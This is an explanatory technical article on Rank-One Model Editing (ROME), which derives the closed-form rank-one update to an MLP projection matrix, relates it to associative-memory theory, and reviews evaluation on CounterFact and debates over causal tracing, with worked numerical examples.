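# The closed-form rank-one update that writes a key-value pair into an MLP weight matrix

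## What does it mean to write a fact into a weight matrix?

Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) is a method for changing a single fact in a language model without retraining it. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to test a hypothesis about where such models store facts. ROME changes one matrix of weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. It calculates the change with a closed-form expression, a formula that a computer evaluates once, whereas training would approach an answer in many small steps. Researchers still build on ROME. For example, *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses it as the base editor for LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, two models that do not generate text strictly from left to right.

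A fact here consists of a subject, a relation and an object. When a GPT model completes "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle", the subject is the Space Needle, the relation is location in a city, and the object is Seattle. The ROME paper's running example changes the object to Paris. A good edit makes the model answer "Paris" however the question is worded, without changing where it places Seattle's other landmarks. An edit works in only one direction. Meng and colleagues found that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits.

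### The layer and its projection matrix

Most of the early experiments use GPT-2 XL, a transformer with 1.5 billion parameters. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each one, called its hidden state. The hidden state passes through 48 layers, and each layer adds two vectors to it. The first comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. The second comes from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token position separately.

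The MLP has three steps. A first matrix expands the normalized hidden state x into a longer vector. A nonlinear function σ then acts on each entry separately, pushing negative entries toward zero. A second matrix, the projection matrix W₀, brings the result back to the original length:

k = σ(W_in x + b_in)

MLP output = W₀k + b

The vectors b_in and b are biases, constants that the layer adds for every input. In GPT-2 XL, the hidden state has 1,600 entries and k has 6,400 (Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli, 2024, *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*), so W₀ has 1,600 rows and 6,400 columns. That is about 10 million numbers, or 0.7 percent of the model's parameters.

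The vector k that enters the projection matrix is the key, and the vector W₀k that the matrix returns is the value. (Attention has its own keys and values, which are unrelated.) The names come from older work that treats a matrix as a memory. When the model reads "Space Needle", a particular key reaches the matrix, and the value it returns helps the later layers predict "Seattle", though no entry of W₀ contains that word. Writing a fact into the matrix means changing its entries so that this key returns a different value, one that leads the later layers to predict "Paris". Because the value is a linear function of the key, linear algebra can give the change in one formula.

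Meng and colleagues chose where to edit using an experiment called causal tracing. They added noise to the subject's tokens, which spoiled the model's answer, and then restored internal vectors to their clean values to see which ones brought the answer back. Restoring MLP outputs at the subject's last token, in the middle layers, raised the probability of the right answer by up to 6.6 percentage points on average. Restoring attention outputs at the same token raised it by 1.6. They chose layer 18 for GPT-2 XL. It is disputed whether tracing is a good guide to the best layer. Kowshik and Feucht (2024), in *Factual Association*, a teaching page from the laboratory of one of ROME's inventors, describe later work by Hase and colleagues in which tracing gave no insight into which layer to edit. The update formula does not depend on how the layer is chosen, since it applies to whichever projection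 matrix one picks.

### The target pair

An edit needs a target pair: the key k∗ that stands for the subject and the value v∗ that makes the model state the new fact. To get the key, Meng and colleagues run the model on short random texts that each end in "Space Needle", read off the 6,400 entries of k at the last token of the name, and average them. (Their paper gives the number of texts as 50 in the main text and 20 in the appendix. *Rebuilding ROME* (Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli, 2024) found that the released code mixed averaged and unaveraged keys in the formula.) To get the value, they freeze all the weights and use gradient descent to adjust the MLP's output vector at that token, step by step, to reduce a loss. One term in the loss favors vectors that make "Paris" the likely continuation. A second term penalizes changes in how the model completes "The Space Needle is a", so that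 the model still describes the Needle as a tower. The key depends only on the subject and the random text before it, so the relation enters only through the value.

The bias b needs one remark, because the vector that gradient descent finds is a full MLP output, bias included. Write that output as v∗ + b. The present output at the target key is W₀k∗ + b. The change that the edit must produce is the difference between the two, and b drops out:

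r = v∗ − W₀k∗

This r is the residual. The other bias, b_in, does its work before the key exists and needs no separate treatment.

### Outer products, rank and least squares

The formula for the edit uses a few pieces of linear algebra, starting with the outer product, which builds a matrix from two vectors by multiplying every entry of one with every entry of the other. For example, if a = (2, 1) and b = (1, 3), the outer product abᵀ is the matrix with rows (2, 6) and (1, 3), where the raised T turns the column b into a row. Every row of this matrix is a multiple of (1, 3) and every column is a multiple of (2, 1), which is what it means for the matrix to have rank one.

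Multiplying such a matrix by an input x gives (abᵀ)x = a(bᵀx), which is a scaled by the dot product of b and x. For x = (1, 0), the dot product is 1 and the output is (2, 1). For x = (3, −1), the dot product is 0, so the output is the zero vector. So b determines how strongly the matrix responds to an input, and a determines the direction of the output. A rank-one change to GPT-2 XL's projection matrix can change about 10 million entries, but the 1,600 + 6,400 = 8,000 numbers in a and b describe it completely.

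The Frobenius norm measures the size of a matrix the way length measures a vector, by taking the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For the matrix above, this gives √(4 + 36 + 1 + 9) = √50, about 7.1. If the columns of a matrix K₀ are keys, then each column of ŴK₀ − W₀K₀ is the change in output for one key when an edited matrix Ŵ replaces W₀. The norm is useful here because its square is the total squared change over all the keys.

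Least squares is a way of approximately solving a set of over-determined equations, meaning more equations than the unknowns can satisfy (Boyd and Vandenberghe, 2018, *Introduction to Applied Linear Algebra*). Suppose a "matrix" consists of one number w, which should return 3 for the key 1 and 5 for the key 2. The first pair requires w = 3 and the second w = 2.5. The least-squares solution is the w that minimizes (w − 3)² + (2w − 5)². Setting the derivative to zero gives 5w = 13, so w = 2.6. The outputs are 2.6 and 5.2, both slightly wrong, with a total squared error of 0.2.

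The equation 5w = 13 is a miniature of the normal equations. For a general problem, minimizing ‖Ax − b‖² over the vector x, Boyd and Vandenberghe set the gradient to zero in the same way and obtain AᵀAx = Aᵀb. The solution is unique when no column of A is a combination of the others. When the unknown is a matrix W that should send the columns of K to the columns of V, Meng and colleagues write the normal equations as

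WKKᵀ = VKᵀ

In the example, K is the row (1, 2) and V is the row (3, 5), so KKᵀ = 1 + 4 = 5 and VKᵀ = 3 + 10 = 13. KKᵀ is the sum of each key's outer product with itself, and it reflects how long the keys are and which directions they favor. For the keys K₀ that an edit should leave alone, this sum is the second-moment matrix C = K₀K₀ᵀ.

### The update

ROME solves a least-squares problem with one hard condition attached. Among all matrices Ŵ that satisfy Ŵk∗ = v∗ exactly, it picks the one that minimizes ‖ŴK₀ − W₀K₀‖², the total squared change in the outputs for the preserved keys. The answer is Ŵ = W₀ + Δ, with

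Δ = r k∗ᵀC⁻¹ / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗)

The residual r is a column of 1,600 numbers that gives the change in output the edit must produce. The row k∗ᵀC⁻¹ has 6,400 numbers and determines how strongly that change is applied to any incoming key. Δ is a scaled outer product of the two, so it has rank one. The formula assumes that C is invertible, and C⁻¹ shifts the row's weight away from directions that the preserved keys use heavily. The denominator, the leverage s, is a single number that scales the row so that its dot product with the target key k∗ is exactly 1. Therefore Δk∗ = r, and Ŵk∗ = W₀k∗ + r = v∗.

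As a two-dimensional example, let W₀ be the identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged, and let the preserved keys be (2, 0) and (0, 1). Then C has rows (4, 0) and (0, 1). Suppose the key (1, 1) should now return (3, 1). The residual is (2, 0). The row k∗ᵀC⁻¹ is (0.25, 1), the leverage is 1.25, and dividing the row by the leverage gives (0.2, 0.8). The update therefore has rows (0.4, 1.6) and (0, 0). Adding it to W₀ sends (1, 1) to (3, 1), but it also moves the output for (2, 0) by 0.8 and the output for (0, 1) by 1.6. The total squared change to the preserved outputs is 3.2, the smallest possible for any matrix that sends (1, 1) to (3, 1).

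### How researchers score an edit

The formula controls vectors inside one layer, but the purpose of an edit is to change what the model writes. To measure that change, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records, each specifying one false fact to write into the model. False facts make a harder test than true ones because the model may already have partly learned a true one. One record changes the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. It includes a prompt for making the edit, two paraphrases of that prompt, and ten neighborhood prompts about other subjects that share the original answer, such as the Turkish Red Crescent, also based in Ankara.

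The scores compare two probabilities after the edit, that of the new object (Glasgow) and that of the old one (Ankara):

- The efficacy score is the percentage of edits after which the new object is more probable than the old one on the editing prompt.
- The paraphrase score is the same percentage on the paraphrases.
- The neighborhood score is the percentage of neighborhood prompts on which the old object, still correct there, remains the more probable.

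The overall score S is the harmonic mean of the three scores, 3 / (1/ES + 1/PS + 1/NS), abbreviated in the order above. A harmonic mean stays close to its lowest input, so an editor can't make up for failing one test by doing very well on the others. Meng and colleagues' results on 7,500 records show this effect. In these results, fine-tuning means ordinary training on the new fact, confined to one layer.

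| GPT-2 XL | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighborhood | Score S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| After fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| After ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |

The plain average for fine-tuning would be 76, but the harmonic mean is 65 because the edit also affected most of the neighbors. The unedited model, shown in the first row, prefers the correct object on only 78.1 percent of the neighborhood prompts, so ROME's 75.4 is a loss of 2.7 points.

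The measured side effects also depend on which neighboring facts are tested. Editing mostly damages facts about related subjects, which random questions seldom cover. An older question-answering benchmark, zsRE, tests for side effects using unrelated facts drawn at random. GPT-2 XL scores 24.2 percent on these facts before editing, and between 23.2 and 24.9 percent after editing by any of the seven methods in Meng and colleagues' comparison, including the fine-tuning that did so much harm in the table.

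These scores remain in use. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) evaluates edits on CounterFact by comparing likelihoods and reports the harmonic mean. But comparing only two candidates is a lenient test. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026), Liu, Xu and colleagues point out that a neighbor passes as long as the old answer is more likely than the new one, even if the model's behavior has otherwise changed a lot. Some papers therefore use a stricter test. *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres* (2025) counts an edit as successful only if the new object is the model's most probable answer.

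Stricter scoring can reject answers that agree with the dataset. When Liu and colleagues tested an unedited Llama 3 model on zsRE questions that it answered in agreement with the dataset, only about 0.5 percent of its answers matched the reference string exactly. Scoring each token separately reduces this problem, but the usual procedure gives the model the correct earlier tokens of the answer while testing the later ones. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) found that every method it tested scored worse when the model had to generate the answer unaided.

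Liu and colleagues propose measuring side effects without reference answers, by how much the edit changes the model's output probabilities on unrelated questions. This more closely resembles ROME's own objective, which also uses the unedited matrix as its standard, whether or not the model's original answers were true.

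## In what sense is an MLP projection a memory?

Two papers from 1972 describe how a matrix can store pairs of vectors. Kohonen (1972), in *Correlation Matrix Memories*, studied the idea as a way of retrieving information by association. Anderson (1972), in *A Simple Neural Network Generating an Interactive Memory*, used it to model one group of neurons that sends signals to another. In both papers the matrix is a sum of outer products, one for each pair of a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ:

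W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + vₙkₙᵀ

In Anderson's network, each entry of W is the strength of the connection between two neurons. Storing a pair changes each connection in proportion to the product of the activities at its two ends. The matrix keeps no separate record of any pair, because all the outer products add up in the same entries.

### Recall and cross-talk

Multiplying W by a stored key kⱼ recalls its value, with some error:

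Wkⱼ = (kⱼᵀkⱼ)vⱼ + the sum of (kᵢᵀkⱼ)vᵢ over all the other pairs i

The first term is the wanted value, scaled by the squared length of its key. The rest is the sum of the other stored values, each weighted by the dot product of its key with kⱼ. If the keys are orthonormal (each has length 1 and any two are at right angles), the scale is 1, the other dot products are 0, and recall is exact. A d-dimensional space can contain at most d such keys.

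Suppose that k₁ = (1, 0) should return (2, 1) and k₂ = (0, 1) should return (1, 3). The sum of outer products is the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 3), which returns both values exactly. Now replace k₂ with (0.6, 0.8), a unit vector whose dot product with k₁ is 0.6. The rows become (2.6, 0.8) and (2.8, 2.4). The matrix now returns (2.6, 2.8) for k₁, which is the right value plus 0.6 times the value for k₂. Kohonen called this error crosstalk. An edit causes it too, since adding a new outer product shifts the output for every old key that is not orthogonal to the new one.

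Anderson calculated that when the stored patterns are uncorrelated, the noise in a recalled pattern has n/M times the power (squared length) of the pattern itself, where n is the number of stored pairs and M is the number of inputs to each receiving neuron. With 6,400 inputs, the length of a key in GPT-2 XL, the noise would be as strong as the signal at 6,400 pairs. Recognizing a pattern as familiar is much easier than reproducing it, because the network can combine the evidence from all N receiving neurons, which raises the signal-to-noise ratio to MN/n.

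Kohonen also showed that the memory still works after losing most of its entries. For one stored pair whose key has entries of +1 and −1, a random sample of the matrix with 100 entries for each component of the value recalls the value with about 10 percent noise. In a matrix the size of GPT-2 XL's W₀, that is 160,000 entries out of 10 million. No single entry in such a memory holds a fact.

### The least-squares memory

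Kohonen and Ruohonen (1973), in *Representation of Associated Data by Matrix Operators*, dropped the requirement of right angles. They put the keys into the columns of a matrix K and the values into the columns of V, and looked for a matrix W with WK = V. Their solution is

W = VK⁺

where K⁺ is the pseudoinverse of K, a matrix that does the work of an inverse when K has none. Recall is exact whenever the keys are linearly independent, meaning that no key is a combination of the others. For the overlapping keys above, this W has rows (2, −0.25) and (1, 3), and it returns both values without error.

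With more keys than dimensions, the keys cannot be linearly independent, and in general no matrix returns every value exactly. VK⁺ then gives the smallest total squared error. It satisfies the normal equations introduced earlier, WKKᵀ = VKᵀ. When KKᵀ has an inverse, the solution becomes

W = VKᵀ(KKᵀ)⁻¹

Here VKᵀ is the sum of outer products from 1972, and the inverse corrects it for the overlap between keys. Kohonen and Ruohonen noted that the same formula gives the linear regression of the values on the keys. Past d pairs, then, the matrix is a compromise among all its pairs, as a regression line is among its data points. GPT-2 XL's projection matrix receives a key at every token of every text, which is far more than 6,400 keys, so it could only be a memory of this approximate kind. (Training need not have left W₀ at the least-squares optimum.)

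### From image generators to language models

In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to an image generator. One of its convolutional layers turns the 512 features at each image location into a 3 × 3 patch with 256 features at each point. Flattening the patch into a vector of 2,304 numbers makes the layer's weights a 2,304 × 512 matrix. A key is the feature vector at one location, and a value is the patch the layer produces there. In a generator trained on pictures of churches, a given key matched similar parts of the scene in many images. Bau and colleagues wrote new pairs into the matrix by solving a constrained least-squares problem, after which the generator drew treetops in place of the tops of towers.

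Meng and colleagues applied this interpretation to the projection matrix of an MLP. The matrix is already rectangular, so it doesn't need flattening. Since a key is a whole vector of activations, a fact about the Space Needle is associated with a direction in a 6,400-dimensional space.

The earlier paper *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) treats each neuron as a separate memory. It uses "key" for the neuron's row of the first matrix, W_in, which determines the inputs that activate the neuron. The neuron's value is the corresponding column of the projection matrix, and its entry in k is the coefficient that scales that column's contribution to the output.

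Geva and colleagues sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer language model with 4,096 neurons in each layer. For each neuron, they retrieved the 25 pieces of training text that activated it most, and graduate students looked for patterns in them. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average. One neuron in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to text about television shows. The evidence on values was weaker. Geva and colleagues converted each value into a prediction of the next word and compared it with the word that actually followed in the neuron's top example. Agreement was close to zero in the first ten layers and rose to 3.5 percent in the upper ones, though a random guess would agree only 0.0004 percent of the time.

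The two readings describe the same multiplication. If w₁ is the first column of W₀ and e₁ is the vector with a 1 in the first place and zeros elsewhere, then W₀ = w₁e₁ᵀ + w₂e₂ᵀ + …, which is Kohonen's sum with orthonormal keys. But Geva and colleagues found that a typical input activates between 10 and 50 percent of a layer's neurons, so the layer's output usually combines many columns. In at least 68 percent of cases, the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of each of its neurons. That favors Meng and colleagues' choice of the whole activation vector as the key, at least for finding what the layer contributes to an answer. The per-neuron reading is still useful for other purposes. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares it with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to extract interpretable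 features, and finds little difference in interpretability.

### When is the description informative?

Bau and colleagues write that any matrix can serve as an associative memory, which raises the question of what the description adds. Take any matrix W₀, even one filled with random numbers. Feed it enough keys K for KKᵀ to have an inverse, and record the outputs V = W₀K. The least-squares memory of those pairs is

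VKᵀ(KKᵀ)⁻¹ = W₀KKᵀ(KKᵀ)⁻¹ = W₀

So every matrix is exactly the memory of its own inputs and outputs. *MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) states this as a theorem about MLPs. (A Hebbian rule changes connections by the product of two activities.) *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) similarly shows that any linear layer trained by gradient descent is equivalent to a key-value memory of its training data, since each step adds outer products of inputs and error signals to the weights. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) describes attention as a short-term memory that the model builds from the current text, and the MLP as a long-term memory.

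These identities are necessarily true, so they are not evidence about how a model recalls facts. Interpreting the projection as a memory becomes informative when it leads to predictions that an experiment could contradict, such as that the MLP at a particular place supplies the fact, or that swapping the stored pairs swaps the facts the model states.

### Causal tracing and the best layer to edit

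Meng and colleagues' evidence for where a model stores facts came from causal tracing. Across 1,000 factual statements, adding noise to the subject lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single hidden state, at the subject's last token in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. When they kept the MLP outputs at that token at their noisy values, restoring hidden states in the lowest layers no longer had this effect, as one would expect if the fact enters through the MLPs above them. Keeping the attention outputs at their noisy values did not produce the same loss. Kowshik and Feucht describe a later experiment with a similar result. Switching off MLPs over ten layers reduced the attributes that researchers could read from the subject's representation by about 88 percent, while switching off attention reduced them by less than 30 percent.

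Meng and colleagues concluded that middle-layer MLPs recall facts while the model processes the subject's last token. They also conjectured that any of these layers could store a given fact equally well.

If tracing finds where a model keeps a fact, one would expect edits to work best there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, already knew. For each fact they measured the tracing effect at several layers and the success of a ROME edit at the same layers. Success here means the rise in the new object's probability, as a fraction of the largest possible rise. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between the two was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. They also calculated how much of the variation in edit success each factor explains:

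| Predictor of edit success | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|
| Choice of layer | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

ROME's average success was above 96 percent at every layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation to explain. But Hase and colleagues found the same pattern when they scored paraphrases and neighboring facts, and when they switched to GPT-2 XL or to zsRE. They also tried edits that more closely resembled tracing, which erased a fact, strengthened it, or made the model give the right answer despite noise added to the subject. Across these variants, the tracing effect explained at most 3.2 percent of the variance in edit success beyond what the choice of layer explained.

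Tracing had pointed to the subject's last token, and ROME does work better there than at other tokens, so Hase and colleagues did not dismiss tracing entirely. To explain their results for layers, they propose that many layers could store a fact and some happen to do so, which is close to Meng and colleagues' conjecture. The experiment does rule out using the trace of a particular fact to choose the layer for editing it.

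Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, offer a more specific explanation. GPT-2 XL's projection matrix maps a key of 6,400 numbers to an output of 1,600, so it sends at least 4,800 dimensions of the key to zero. Two subjects' keys can differ in those dimensions without affecting the output. A rank-one update can make the output depend on that difference. The edit then works by opening a pathway the model was not using, whether or not the layer held the original fact.

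Makelov and colleagues found that copying activations from one prompt to another along one carefully chosen direction in an MLP's activations could change the model's answer about the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome. When they removed the part of that direction that the projection matrix sends to zero, the effect disappeared. Copying the entire activation vector also did almost nothing, although it should have worked if that MLP had been supplying the city. They also showed that ROME edits across a wide range of GPT-2 XL's middle layers are approximately equivalent to interventions along a single direction. A key that identifies the subject is therefore enough for ROME to succeed at a layer.

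A successful edit is thus weak evidence for where a model stores something, and Wang and Veitch (2025) found the same for attention heads in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* Earlier work had identified 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads as the place where it represents truthfulness. With the earlier editing method, editing these heads gave much better results than editing random ones, but that advantage came from the method being poor. When Wang and Veitch used the best edit they could find for each set, random heads often did just as well. They also tried editing one randomly chosen head at a time, and 5 of the 24 heads they tried matched fine-tuning of the whole model.

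More recent results on tracing are mixed. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared tracing effects with edit success across the layers of two such models. The rank correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits kept working in layers with weak tracing effects. The 0.98 is compatible with the correlation of −0.13 from Hase and colleagues, which compares different facts at one layer. Tracing can find a good region for facts in general and still fail to distinguish one fact from another. Its result for a single fact can also change with the prompt's wording. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing placed the Eiffel Tower's location at layers 16, 12 and 20 for three wordings of the prompt.

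### Exchanging the memory

A more direct test is to replace the supposed memory with another. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) describes small transformers trained to pick out a key from among irrelevant tokens and return its value. After training, the researchers replaced the MLP with one that stored different facts and changed nothing else. The transformers gave the new answers more than 99 percent of the time, so they were retrieving the facts from the MLP and had not memorized them in attention. They reached this level only after the researchers changed the architecture in several ways, including removing the residual connections that let information bypass the MLP. The result shows that a transformer can use its MLP as a replaceable memory, though an ordinary pretrained model may not do so.

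Garcia and colleagues worked out how many facts such an MLP can hold. They count a fact as stored if the output has a larger dot product with the right value than with any other, which is all that a language model needs in order to rank the right word first. This is a much weaker demand than exact recall. For random keys and values, the cross-talk in their construction grows in proportion to

√(F log F / (md))

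where F is the number of facts, m the number of neurons and d the length of the embeddings. The signal stays near 1, so F can be far larger than m before cross-talk drowns it out. Capacity then grows almost in proportion to the number of weights, as earlier measurements on trained language models suggest. Garcia and colleagues argue that models with one fact in each neuron cannot reach this rate, which is another point against a strict per-neuron reading. They also found that a fact needs some margin over its competitors to be usable, because attention delivers a slightly noisy key.

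In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) ran the opposite exchange and got a result that the memory reading does not predict. They trained a one-layer transformer on random facts with learned embeddings, the vectors that represent each subject at the input. Each subject's embedding came to approximate a sum of vectors, one per attribute, and the MLP learned to select the queried attribute. They then froze the MLP and gave the subjects new embeddings that encoded new facts. The model answered correctly without retraining, whereas an MLP that had stored the original pairs would have needed new weights.

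These experiments show that small transformers can recall facts in either way. The selector account is harder to apply directly to GPT-2 XL, whose tokenizer splits "Space Needle" into "Space", "Need" and "le", none of which could carry the building's location by itself. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that the sum of attributes may form in intermediate layers here, so that later layers only select from it. Some component would still have to supply the attributes when the model recognizes the name, and the experiments that switched off MLPs suggest that the MLPs do much of this.

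## How is the rank-one solution derived?

The update formula holds for any matrix, whether or not the model's facts are stored there. It solves the constrained least-squares problem stated earlier: minimize ‖ŴK₀ − W₀K₀‖² subject to Ŵk∗ = v∗. In GPT-2 XL, Ŵ has 10.24 million entries, but the constraint gives only 1,600 equations, one per entry of v∗. Infinitely many matrices therefore map k∗ to v∗, and the formula gives the one with the smallest squared error.

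Meng and colleagues assume that W₀ is the least-squares memory of some keys K₀ and values V, and they minimize ‖ŴK₀ − V‖². Gupta and colleagues instead compare ŴK₀ with W₀K₀, the outputs the layer already produces, so they need no assumption about how training arrived at W₀. The two objectives are the same when V = W₀K₀, which W₀ fits exactly. For any other V, the rank-one formula is the solution only if W₀ already fits V as well as possible. Otherwise, the best Ŵ would also correct old errors unrelated to the edit. It is therefore safer to read the formula as preserving the layer's current outputs.

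### The Lagrangian

At an ordinary minimum, the gradient is zero. With a condition attached, the gradient can be nonzero, because the error may still fall in directions that would break the condition. In that case the gradient of the error must be a weighted sum of the gradients of the conditions, and the weights are the Lagrange multipliers. There are 1,600 conditions here, so the multipliers form a vector Λ with 1,600 entries. The Lagrangian puts the error and the weighted conditions into one expression:

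L(Ŵ, Λ) = ½‖ŴK₀ − V‖² − Λᵀ(Ŵk∗ − v∗)

The ½ cancels a factor of 2 in the derivative and does not move the minimum.

The gradient with respect to Ŵ has two parts. For a single number w, the derivative of ½(wk − v)² is (wk − v)k, and the matrix version is (ŴK₀ − V)K₀ᵀ. In the second part, the entry of Ŵ in row i and column j is multiplied by Λᵢkⱼ, where kⱼ is entry j of k∗. The derivative with respect to that entry is therefore Λᵢkⱼ, and all these derivatives together make up the outer product Λk∗ᵀ. Setting the whole gradient to zero gives

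ŴK₀K₀ᵀ = VK₀ᵀ + Λk∗ᵀ

These are the normal equations with one extra term. In *Lecture slides for Introduction to Applied Linear Algebra*, Boyd and Vandenberghe likewise describe the conditions for constrained least squares as an extension of the normal equations.

The old matrix satisfies the normal equations without the extra term, W₀K₀K₀ᵀ = VK₀ᵀ. Subtracting them, and writing C for K₀K₀ᵀ, leaves

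(Ŵ − W₀)C = Λk∗ᵀ

The values V have dropped out. An editor therefore needs no list of what the layer stores, only the second moments of the keys. Multiplying on the right by C⁻¹ gives the form of the update:

Δ = Λk∗ᵀC⁻¹

Because C is symmetric, this is the same as Λ(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ, which is how Meng and colleagues write it.

The remaining unknown is Λ, and the condition determines it. Multiplying the last equation by k∗ gives Δk∗ = Λ(k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗) = sΛ, where s is the leverage. The condition requires Δk∗ to equal the residual r, so

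Λ = r / s

Δ = r k∗ᵀC⁻¹ / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗)

*Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026) gives the formula in this form. Multiplying C by a nonzero constant doesn't change the update, because the constant cancels between the numerator and the denominator. The average E[kkᵀ] can therefore replace the sum K₀K₀ᵀ. For the same reason, an implementation can rescale C⁻¹k∗ to length 1, as long as it adjusts Λ to match.

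The dimensions can be checked against GPT-2 XL, with N standing for the number of preserved keys:

| Quantity | Rows × columns |
|---|---|
| W₀, Ŵ and Δ | 1,600 × 6,400 |
| K₀ | 6,400 × N |
| V | 1,600 × N |
| C | 6,400 × 6,400 |
| k∗ | 6,400 × 1 |
| v∗, r and Λ | 1,600 × 1 |
| s | 1 × 1 |

Both sides of (Ŵ − W₀)C = Λk∗ᵀ are 1,600 × 6,400 matrices. The number of preserved keys, N, no longer appears as a dimension because the keys enter the equation only through C, whose size does not depend on N.

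### Why the change has rank one

Nothing in the problem asked for a change of rank one. The reason for it is easiest to see one row at a time. Each row of Ŵ produces one entry of the output. The total squared error is a sum over rows, and each of the 1,600 equations involves a single row, so the problem splits into 1,600 smaller ones. In row i, the task is to find the change δᵢ (written as a column) that minimizes

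δᵢᵀCδᵢ

subject to δᵢᵀk∗ = rᵢ, where rᵢ is entry i of the residual.

The problem for each row of Δ has the same C and k∗ and differs only in rᵢ, and its solution is proportional to rᵢ. Every row of Δ is therefore a multiple of k∗ᵀC⁻¹, so Δ has rank one, unless r is zero, in which case the layer already returns v∗ and Δ is zero. An edit with several target keys combines several such rows, so its rank can be higher.

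Because ΔC = Λk∗ᵀ, anyone who knows C and has the weights from before and after the edit can recover the direction of the target key. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* presents an attack that uses this property. For a ROME edit, the attack scores each candidate key by its cosine similarity to k∗, which is the dot product of the two keys after scaling each to length 1.

### Why there is only one minimum

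Because the problem is convex, a zero gradient is enough to show that a point is a minimum. The squared error, as a function of Ŵ, never curves downward in any direction, and the matrices that satisfy the condition form a flat set that contains the straight line between any two of its members. A matrix that solves the Lagrangian equations therefore has the lowest error of any matrix in that set.

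Boyd and Vandenberghe also verify the solution directly, by comparing it with every alternative, and their argument carries over to matrices. Suppose that Δ + E is another change that meets the condition. Both changes send k∗ to r, so Ek∗ = 0. The squared norm of a matrix A is the trace of AAᵀ, where the trace (tr) is the sum of the diagonal entries. Expanding the cost of the alternative gives

‖(Δ + E)K₀‖² = ‖ΔK₀‖² + ‖EK₀‖² + 2 tr(ΔCEᵀ)

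Substituting Λk∗ᵀ for ΔC in the last term turns the trace into tr(Λ(Ek∗)ᵀ), which is zero because Ek∗ is zero. The objective is therefore exactly ‖EK₀‖² larger for the alternative than for Δ. When C is invertible, ‖EK₀‖² is zero only if E is zero, so Δ is the only minimizer.

The derivation inverts C once, to isolate Δ. C is invertible when the preserved keys span all 6,400 dimensions, which takes 6,400 linearly independent keys. Gupta and colleagues report that in practice the number of preserved keys is much larger and that C was always invertible. The derivation also divides by s, which is nonzero if the preserved keys span the space. For any nonzero vector x, xᵀCx is the sum of the squared dot products of x with the preserved keys, so it is positive under this condition. xᵀC⁻¹x is then positive too, so s is positive for every nonzero target key.

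The minimum can be unique even when C is not invertible. Applied to this problem, Boyd and Vandenberghe's general condition requires that k∗ be nonzero and that k∗ and the preserved keys together span the space. Suppose the only preserved key is (1, 0) and the target key is (1, 1). C has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), so it has no inverse and the formula fails. The minimum is still unique, because only one allowed change leaves the output for (1, 0) unchanged, and that change sends (0, 1) to r. If the target key is (1, 0) instead, the minimum is not unique, because the output for (0, 1) can change by any amount without affecting the objective.

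### An example with three preserved keys

Let W₀ be the 2 × 2 identity matrix, and let the preserved keys be (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1). The key k∗ = (1, 0) should now return v∗ = (3, 0). Adding the outer product of each preserved key with itself gives C, and inverting C gives C⁻¹:

C has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2)

C⁻¹ has rows (2/3, −1/3) and (−1/3, 2/3)

The old output for k∗ is (1, 0), so the residual is r = (2, 0). The vector C⁻¹k∗ is the first column of C⁻¹, which is (2/3, −1/3). Its dot product with k∗ is the leverage, s = 2/3. The multipliers are Λ = r/s = (3, 0). The update is the outer product of Λ and C⁻¹k∗:

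Δ has rows (2, −1) and (0, 0)

Ŵ has rows (3, −1) and (0, 1)

Multiplying Ŵ by (1, 0) gives (3, 0), as the condition requires. The Lagrangian equation also holds, since ΔC has rows (3, 0) and (0, 0), the same as Λk∗ᵀ. (Its nonzero row is a multiple of k∗, so an attacker who computed ΔC would find the target key there.) The effect on the preserved keys is as follows:

| Preserved key | Old output | New output | Squared change |
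|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (3, 0) | 4 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 1 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | 1 |

The total is 6. To confirm that nothing does better, consider every change that meets the condition. The first column of the change must be (2, 0), and the second column can be any pair (t, u). The total squared disturbance is then

4 + (2 + t)² + t² + 2u²

The terms in t are smallest at t = −1, where they add up to 2, and the term in u is smallest at u = 0. The minimum is therefore 6, and only the ROME update reaches it.

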